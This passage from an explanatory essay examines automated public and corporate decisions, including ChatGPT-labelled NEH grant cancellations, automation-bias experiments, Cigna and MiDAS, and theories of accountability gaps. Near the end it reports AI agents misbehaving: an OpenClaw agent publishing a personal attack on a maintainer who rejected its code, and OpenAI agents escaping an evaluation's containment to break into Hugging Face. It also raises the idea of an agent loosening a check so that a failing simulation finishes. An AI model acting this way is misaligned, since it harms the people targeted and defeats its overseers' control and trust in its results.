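McDonald nevertheless noticed that some of the explanations made little sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". He also acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald had no real power to stop the cancellations, so the explanations did not have to persuade him.

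Neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged roughly 400 other Biden-era grants for DEI. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox and Cavanaugh presumed these were wasteful too, unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. They kept only about 40 grants in total, including one for the papers of George Washington, so a "No" from ChatGPT gave a project little protection.

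The losses affected people who had arranged their work around the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. She said the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job. Officials cancelled the grant less than a month before it was due to start.

### The ruling and the attempt to blame ChatGPT

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful for three reasons. Two were constitutional:

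- **Free speech:** The government may choose which activities to fund, but it may not withdraw grants for private work because it dislikes the viewpoint. McMahon found that it had done this to projects it associated with DEI, and had also penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection:** The officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that a documentary about the 1873 Colfax Massacre of Black Americans was DEI, explaining, "It's focused on a singular race."

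The third reason was that Congress had given DOGE no authority over the agency's grants.

The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and reduced spending, that McDonald had made the final decisions, and that the dispute belonged in a different court. It also argued, in McMahon's summary, that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing and not the government's. Fox had called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

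McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and used the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could identify a grant he had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation. Fox had also defended some of the labels under oath. The ruling is persuasive on this evidence and leaves agencies little room to treat software as an independent decision-maker. It does not settle whether blaming the tool works in other settings.

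More accurate labels would not have made the cancellations lawful. McMahon wrote that many of the classifications were incoherent, but that this did not affect her conclusion on free speech, because officials had deliberately singled out projects for ideas they disfavoured. Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity.

The court permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, and the agency has begun restoring grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. A higher court may still change the result.

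### What honesty would have changed for the grant holders

The officials did make false or misleading statements. On 31 March, Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. DOGE staff also wrote the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them. McDonald had allowed them to use his name, but McMahon called this a "fig leaf" that hid who had made the decision. The staff also told recipients in the notices that their grants had failed to comply with the terms, without having checked whether this was true.

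The grant holders would still have lost their money if Fox and his colleagues had been truthful, because DOGE was ready to go ahead without McDonald's support and an honest notice would still have cancelled the grant. DOGE also made the policy public, announcing on X in May 2025 that it had cancelled the grants and that future money would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

Concealment made it harder to find out how officials had chosen the grants. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and wrongly presented them as the complete record. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered fuller disclosure. But she had already suspended the cancellations in July 2025, before she knew about ChatGPT, so the missing documents did not prevent that first remedy.

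### What the two cases establish

In Birmingham, an AI error introduced a false statement into a decision that people otherwise made themselves. The evidence so far does not suggest that anyone meant to mislead the advisory group about the match, so the case shows that an AI error can reach a public body without deception, even when several officials could have stopped it. It does not show that the error caused the ban, because the group had already given its advice and the human errors did more damage.

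In the grants case, the harm was much larger and the chatbot was more central to the process. Officials relied on a label and a sentence from ChatGPT instead of reading an application and judging the project. The harm required no deception, but it was not accidental, since the officials wanted to cancel grants and said so. The case is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can lead well-meaning officials into a harmful decision.

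It is also unclear how many grants would have survived without ChatGPT. Fox had already built a list of search terms such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and officials cancelled most of the grants that had no DEI flag. ChatGPT's clearest contribution was a written reason for each classification, without anyone having to think of one. A keyword search could have selected projects just as quickly, but it would not have written explanations that looked as if they came from an individual review.

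A more accurate chatbot would probably have changed little in either case. The Birmingham report would still have contained seven errors, and DOGE would still have had an unlawful reason for cancelling grants. Better checking could have removed the invented match from the Birmingham report, but it would not have been enough at the NEH, where McDonald spotted bad explanations and the officials who controlled the list overruled him.

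## Why human reviewers miss a system's errors

To catch a system's mistake, a reviewer needs time to look at the case, information that did not come from the system, the skill to recognise an error, the authority to overrule the result and a reason to make the effort. If even one of these is missing, the share of errors that reviewers catch (*d* in the formula for lasting errors) can fall close to zero. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, Michael McDonald saw that some of ChatGPT's explanations made little sense, but he had no real authority. Birmingham's safety advisory group could have disregarded a false claim about a football match, but it relied on the police for its information.

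Automation bias can lower *d* even when reviewers seem to have everything they need. It leads to commission errors, in which a person abandons a correct judgement because the system gave wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) defines both, using terms from aviation psychology. Many experiments on automation bias come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

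### Doctors who follow wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

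| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the image and choose any rating, so they had both the information and the authority to overrule the suggestion. Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

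The table compares the radiologists' results with good and bad advice, but doesn't show how they did without advice. Some of the 79.7% probably reflects help from correct suggestions, so the drop overstates how much worse bad advice made them than working alone. Other research does suggest that bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

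A trial with a chatbot found a smaller but still serious effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan with 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

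Physicians with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group scored about 62% on the three with errors. The training did not prevent this gap, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether it helped.

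### Cancers that the software did not flag

Omission errors are harder for a reviewer to avoid because there is no claim to check. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first examined mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they used a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas, while cameras tracked their eyes.

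AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports results for 60 cases, including 14 in which an AI tool failed to flag a cancer. Readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone, but 39% with the tool. With the tool, they also looked slightly less closely, fixing their eyes on 0.44 points a second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain the whole drop in detection, so readers may also have looked at suspicious areas and judged them harmless because the tool had not marked them.

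On healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly flagged, however, readers correctly gave the all-clear more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). The tool displayed a score from 0 to 100 beside each flag, and in one published example the scores were only 10 and 35. Low scores may have reassured readers about areas they would otherwise have found suspicious. Readers without the tool cleared only 21% of these healthy mammograms, which suggests that the test cases were unusually difficult, so none of these percentages describes ordinary screening.

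Less experienced readers of medical scans may be more likely to believe an AI's false flags. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI had flagged a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

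A designer might program the software to withhold its advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Fewer of them followed bad advice, but they missed more real problems.

### Why the results differ

A study of pathologists seems to contradict the mammography results. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with a real AI system at least two weeks later. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit each.

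The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI led an expert from a wrong answer to a right one. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it made them larger. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

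Much of the gap between this study and the mammography study comes from what the researchers counted. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Dratsch and colleagues reported accuracy separately for the mammograms with wrong suggestions, which were 12 of the 40 in the second set, or 30%. Across the whole set, the drop of 59.9 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists amounts to about 18 additional errors per 100 mammograms, compared with about 11 for very experienced radiologists. More than half of the pathologists had over 15 years' experience, so 11% against 7% is the fairer comparison, though still a rough one. The AI may not have caused some of the 38 harmful changes, because people estimating by eye often give a different answer the second time.

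The choice of participants matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several studies that found automation bias had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. This can't fully explain the bias, since the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work. The difficulty of checking an output probably plays a part, as the review of medical education reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify.

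All these experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because wrong advice was common in them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a target in a series of images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers of a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases get little practice at finding mistakes and have little reason to expect one.

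### Effort, skill and attitudes

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied the conditions of review for 2,784 people in the United States. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, but the researchers had written the figures. Each person saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment.

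People caught 82% of figures with a mistake such as a swapped digit and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to apply the rules about which emissions count. A reviewer who can spot a typing error may still be unable to tell whether a system has applied the law correctly.

Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so its accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the first group). The task counted accepting a wrong figure and rejecting a correct one as equal mistakes, but in a fraud investigation, accepting a false accusation does far more damage than rechecking a sound one. Requiring extra work from reviewers who object can therefore increase harm without lowering accuracy.

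A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Neither did showing them three right or three wrong figures at the start, so the ten correct suggestions that opened the mammography study may not explain much of its result. People who disliked AI and automation were more accurate than those who liked them, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Only 1,230 participants answered the attitude survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence about extra work.

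Public officials might also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands involving decisions about teachers. People were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In an experiment with 904 members of the public, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

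The selective use of advice did not appear among 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these officials were unusually alert to discrimination because the experiment took place shortly after the scandal over false fraud accusations against Dutch parents who claimed childcare benefits. That explanation is plausible but untested. Their results support the concern that officials use advice selectively, but do not show that officials in general do so.

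### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The doctors in these experiments looked at the cases, but company doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, could reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file, according to an investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. According to Consumer Action's summary, *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), an algorithm flagged claims for tests or procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches.

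Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said, according to Becker's Payer's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons.

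Cigna disputed the report. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and that the checks don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. The documents show how little time the doctors spent on claims, but not how many denials were wrong. The doctors had the skill to judge a claim and the authority to approve it, but they lacked time and the patient's file. They also had little reason to ask for either, because Cigna saves money on each denial.

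A doctor's signature may have led some patients to believe that a doctor had considered their case. If Cigna had told them how the review worked, more might have appealed. But the algorithm would still have flagged the same claims, and the doctors would still have signed the denials without reading the files.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify unemployment insurance fraud and set penalties, often without staff involvement. The state's first review found that 93% of the fraud findings it checked were wrong. That review covered only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) made clear at the time, and a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database puts the number reviewed at 22,427. News reports often give 93% as the error rate for all of MiDAS's findings.

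The final figure was lower. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency said it had reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer made alone. If that total includes the first batch with its results unchanged, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest. It also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases that the computer started and then referred to an investigator.

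In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. These cases were still false positives for fraud, and the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Part of the problem was a fault in importing data, so the system often issued accusations without the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

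The error rate was lower among cases referred to investigators (44%, compared with 85%), but this may not be due to their work because the two groups of cases are not strictly comparable. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and its announcement does not explain how it chose which cases to refer. The referred cases may have had stronger evidence from the start. The review also left out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved through appeals, and the share of such cases may have differed between the groups.

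The figures also cover only people who received a penalty, so they leave out anyone an investigator cleared. Suppose that investigators received 100 cases with the same mix as the computer's own findings, 85 unfounded and 15 sound, and upheld all the sound ones. They would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 unfounded cases for 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong. The published figures therefore can't show whether investigators caught far more errors than the two percentages suggest, or received better cases and caught very few.

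Thousands of errors remained in cases where staff were involved. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the agency's reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in these cases. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and treated the result as evidence that the person had worked while claiming benefits. Robodebt used a similar method. A staff member who relied on the same average would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information.

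Some of these findings were reversed for lack of proof, not because evidence showed innocence. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency dropped any finding based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures. But neither the averaging nor the data fault depended on anyone lying, and disclosing them would not have supplied the missing pay records.

### Oversight as a justification for weak systems

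In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that requiring human review can even make matters worse, because an agency can answer critics of a flawed system by pointing to the reviewer, which makes the system look acceptable. Green proposes that agencies show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that their form of oversight works in tests. The public could then examine and approve the proposal.

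ProPublica's account of Cigna fits this argument well, since the doctors' signatures could meet a requirement for medical review without any review taking place. The evidence that people cannot oversee algorithms at all is weaker. Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County were less likely to follow risk scores when a fault had made them wrong, and the pathologists kept most of their correct answers when the AI made mistakes. The effect of oversight varies so much with its design that Green's demand for tests is convincing, even if his view of reviewers is too pessimistic.

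A common proposal is to have reviewers decide before they see the system's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions compared with showing an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an office that chooses a design by staff preference may pick a less effective one.

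Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 US clinicians did better when they saw a customised GPT-4's analysis before or after giving their own answer. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial is a poor test of whether answering first helps clinicians catch them. When clinicians answered first, the AI saw their answers and often repeated them, which made its analysis much less useful as a second opinion. In a sample of cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

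Deciding before they see the system's answer does not fully protect reviewers either. The pathologists had worked alone before they saw the AI's estimates, and the 46 physicians who used the citation system CORA had also answered first, yet some in both groups gave up correct answers.

Warnings may help if they direct attention to the right cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The researchers calculated the lights and ratings from the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval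 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light is also automated advice, and a green light on a wrong answer could make that answer harder to question.

Replacing the human reviewer with an AI agent may not remove the bias. In the pilot study by Roy and colleagues, agents first answered a question about a medical image and then received a false finding. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, gave up a correct answer in one of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool, and in ten of 13 when the same finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The finding also reached the agent in a different way in each version, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the difference. Thirteen cases are also too few for a precise estimate.

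Having to justify a decision can give reviewers a reason to look harder. Dratsch told the RSNA, the radiologists' society that published his study, that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) had tested this with a simulated flight task. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds.

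A rule requiring written reasons might have a similar effect, depending on its design. The results of Beck and colleagues suggest that reviewers will overrule the system less often if they have to give a reason only when they overrule it. It would be better to require a short reason for approvals as well, at least in a random sample of cases. Reviewers also have to write the reasons themselves. The labels on the cancelled humanities grants all had written rationales, but ChatGPT had supplied many of them.

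It is easy to audit how quickly reviewers approve a system's decisions, because most software already records when a reviewer opens and closes a case. Such an audit would have exposed 1.2-second denials immediately. But it can only catch reviews that were too short, because a longer review isn't necessarily a good one. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy, although slower participants were somewhat more accurate after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences. Staff who know about the audit can also leave a case open while they do something else.

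Planting errors measures the reviewers' work more directly. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. A benefits agency could add invented cases with known mistakes to the queue and remove them before they affect anyone. If reviewers caught 40 out of 100, the agency would know that *d* was about 40% for errors of that kind, with a margin of roughly ten percentage points either way. The planted mistakes would need to resemble real ones. If the agency planted only swapped digits, it might conclude that reviewers catch four errors in five, even though they miss most cases where the system misapplied a rule.

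## Who answers when no person has decided

A caseworker who signs a machine's decision without being able to check it has not really made that decision, and the software cannot be held accountable for it. The person harmed may then find that everyone involved can blame someone else. Scholars have offered several explanations for this, which lead to different remedies.

### One stopped payment

An imaginary case helps to compare them. A woman rents a flat in a house that the owner has split into three. Her housing benefit stops because fraud-detection software has linked her to an undeclared partner, who is in fact the neighbour upstairs. Four parties had a part in this:

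- The vendor trained the software on past fraud cases and met the accuracy target in its contract. It bought the address data from another company.
- The agency chose the score at which payments stop. In its own tests, 4 in every 100 stopped payments were wrong.
- The caseworker sees the score but not the reasons for it. She has three minutes to confirm each stop, and no power to restart a payment.
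- The minister promised to recover a fixed sum from fraud, and leaves individual cases to officials.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm involving computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, updates them for machine learning.

| Barrier | What it means | In the tenant's case |
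|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contribute that nobody can tell whose fault caused the harm | The address company, the vendor and the agency each supplied part of the error |
| Bugs | People treat faults as a natural hazard of software | The vendor calls the mistake a normal statistical error |
| The computer as scapegoat | Blaming the machine draws attention away from the people behind it | Officials tell the tenant that "the system" found a partner |
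| Ownership without liability | Companies profit from software while disclaiming responsibility for the harm it does | The vendor's contract rules out claims over wrong results |

Machine learning has made the excuse about bugs more plausible. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, which will misclassify some patients even if its developers did everything properly. But if accuracy falls well below 94% in use, the developers can pass off their negligence as the same kind of error.

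Nissenbaum's barriers make an existing fault hard to find. In the tenant's case, nobody checked whether the address data distinguished between flats in the same house, and better records of who did what would help an investigator discover this. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines there is no such fault to find. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual describes how it will behave, so control, and therefore responsibility, passes from the manufacturer to the operator. This transfer fails when a machine keeps learning during use. In one example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this,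 and nobody instructed the lift to do it.

The gap seems narrower than Matthias suggests, because an organisation can often predict how many errors a system will make even if it cannot predict which ones. The housing agency could not have known that the software would link this tenant to her neighbour, but it did know that if it stopped 1,000 payments a month, about 40 would be stopped wrongly. It can answer for accepting that number and for how quickly it finds the 40 people. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. For a public agency, that kind of responsibility covers much of what a victim would want to ask about.

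People often blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame. Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running, but news reports blamed human error.

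Elish also mentions the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She partly deserved the blame, because she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. But accident investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. The caseworker in the tenant's case is in the same position, since her name is on the decision and she could not have checked it in three minutes.

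Dan Davies, a former bank regulator, is concerned more with whether complaints reach anyone who can act on them than with fault. His book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) introduced the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that produces decisions for which no identifiable person is responsible. According to a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a sink must also prevent the affected person's reaction from influencing the system. The tenant can ring a call centre, but its staff cannot see her score, change it or pass her complaint to whoever chose the threshold. The officials who left a telephone number off the Robodebt letters also blocked this kind of feedback.

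Davies set out to condemn these arrangements but came to think that a modern economy cannot do without them, as he explained in Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025). A judge who follows the written law instead of a personal preference also avoids a kind of individual responsibility, and most people want judges to do so. Davies proposes that people are accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. This would excuse the caseworker but not the head of the agency, who can change the threshold. Taken literally, the rule excuses too much, since a surgeon cannot undo an operation but still has to answer for it.

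These explanations are compatible, and each fits some part of the tenant's case. Davies's is probably the most useful to her, because she needs someone who hears about the mistake and can restart the payment, even if that person does not know whose fault it was.

### Arrangements that effort cannot fix

Nguyen and colleagues argue that it is too optimistic to speak only of barriers to accountability. In some arrangements, they say, nobody can explain the conduct, accept a judgement and face consequences, so accountability is impossible until somebody changes the arrangement. They call this constitutive unaccountability.

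They drew up their list of conditions from 15 papers, chosen after a search that returned 472 results, and from interviews with 27 AI professionals. Thirteen interviewees had a technical background, seven had a legal one and seven worked on the social side of AI. The list has 20 conditions in nine categories, each with a question that an auditor can ask about a particular system. Two of the conditions came up in the interviews but in none of the papers. Some interviewees gave no legal or philosophical reason for their claim that nobody can punish an AI system. The interviews also suggested that people who build or run AI systems are often unaware of the standards that apply to them. Training might make them more aware, but adding more standards would not.

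Some conditions are easier to remove than others. An organisation that has spread responsibility across many teams can name one person to answer for the system. Other conditions require new liability rules or different commercial incentives, and the companies that benefit from the current rules and incentives will resist. Some conditions are permanent. No reform will make software capable of remorse, so lawmakers can only make people liable in its place or restrict its use.

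Nguyen and colleagues tried their questions on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. After maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used a human-looking identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

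Using three public sources, the researchers found 17 of their 20 conditions in OpenClaw. The high count is not very surprising, because several of the questions are about whether the software is a legal person, or can understand and learn from consequences, and the answer would also be no for a pocket calculator. By the researchers' account, OpenClaw was also the most autonomous publicly documented system of its kind, which made a high count likely. Their central claim is hard to disprove, because any arrangement that people later make accountable counts as one they have changed.

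The incident still shows how a person can have nobody to question. Shambaugh did not know the operator's name, which a registration rule could have supplied if the operator had obeyed it. The agent's human identity came from the software's default settings, and the researchers do not treat it as a deliberate disguise. If the agent had presented itself as a machine, fewer readers might have sympathised with it, but the attack would still have been online and the operator unknown.

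### The people who chose the system

A common reply is that somebody always chose to build the system, buy it or switch it on. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the technology ethicist Deborah Johnson argues that responsibility gaps depend on how people decide to allocate responsibility, and that complicated technology does not make them inevitable.

Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot supports her. In November 2022, after a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

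According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

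Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He did not ask whether anyone at the airline could have predicted the chatbot's answer. His approach is a practical answer to Matthias, because a court can judge how much care an organisation took even if nobody there foresaw the particular mistake. The US judge in the humanities grants case likewise refused to let the government blame ChatGPT.

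Moffatt's case was easy, though, because he had kept a screenshot, the loss was a definite sum, and an employee had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. It still took him 15 months to win C$812. The tenant has no screenshot of her score and may not know that a score exists.

Courts cannot always apply such a broad standard. In *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, Cofone argues that companies that process personal data are generally liable only for breaking a specific rule or promise. A company can therefore complete every required assessment and escape responsibility for the harm it later causes. Cofone contrasts this with driving, where someone who kept to the speed limit can still be liable for a crash under the general principle of negligence.

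Johnson's argument also applies to AI agents that act without step-by-step instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, notes that nobody individually directed the roughly 17,600 actions. But people at OpenAI had instructed the system to attempt advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben rejects the claim that the system went "rogue", because it kept pursuing the goal people had set.

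The reply is weakest when the people who chose the system have disappeared. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. They suggest giving such agents a limited legal personality, and compare this to maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. The comparison works best for an agent with money. A court that seized a penniless agent would have nothing to sell, and the agent, unlike a ship, might have copies running elsewhere. Requiring a registered and insured owner from the start looks simpler.

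Johnson's side has the stronger argument in nearly all the cases where automated decisions have hurt people so far, because an agency or company chose the system and could be made to pay. But this settles only who ought to answer for the harm. We cannot tell from a payment made afterwards how the people involved behave beforehand, when they do not expect to be questioned.

### Expecting to answer

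Accountability can prevent harm as well as remedy it. DeBardeleben, a computer scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a physics simulation that keeps failing. A scientist could get it to finish by loosening a numerical check, but that might hide a real problem, and the scientist knows that colleagues may find out, which could damage the scientist's career. An AI agent with the same task has no career to protect. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down after a bad decision, and training may well make such a decision less likely, but other people bear the consequences.

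DeBardeleben partly accepts that responsibility should rest with the organisation that deploys the agent. He worries that liability then arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact" unless the organisation turns it into controls that apply before the agent acts. He recommends that the process that proposes an action never be the only one to approve and audit it. He did not test this argument, but psychologists have studied how expecting to be held accountable affects people.

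*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people learn, before they have formed an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People tend to give an audience what it wants if they already know what that is, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves. A caseworker who will have to explain only why she missed a savings target therefore has little reason to look harder at the tenant's file.

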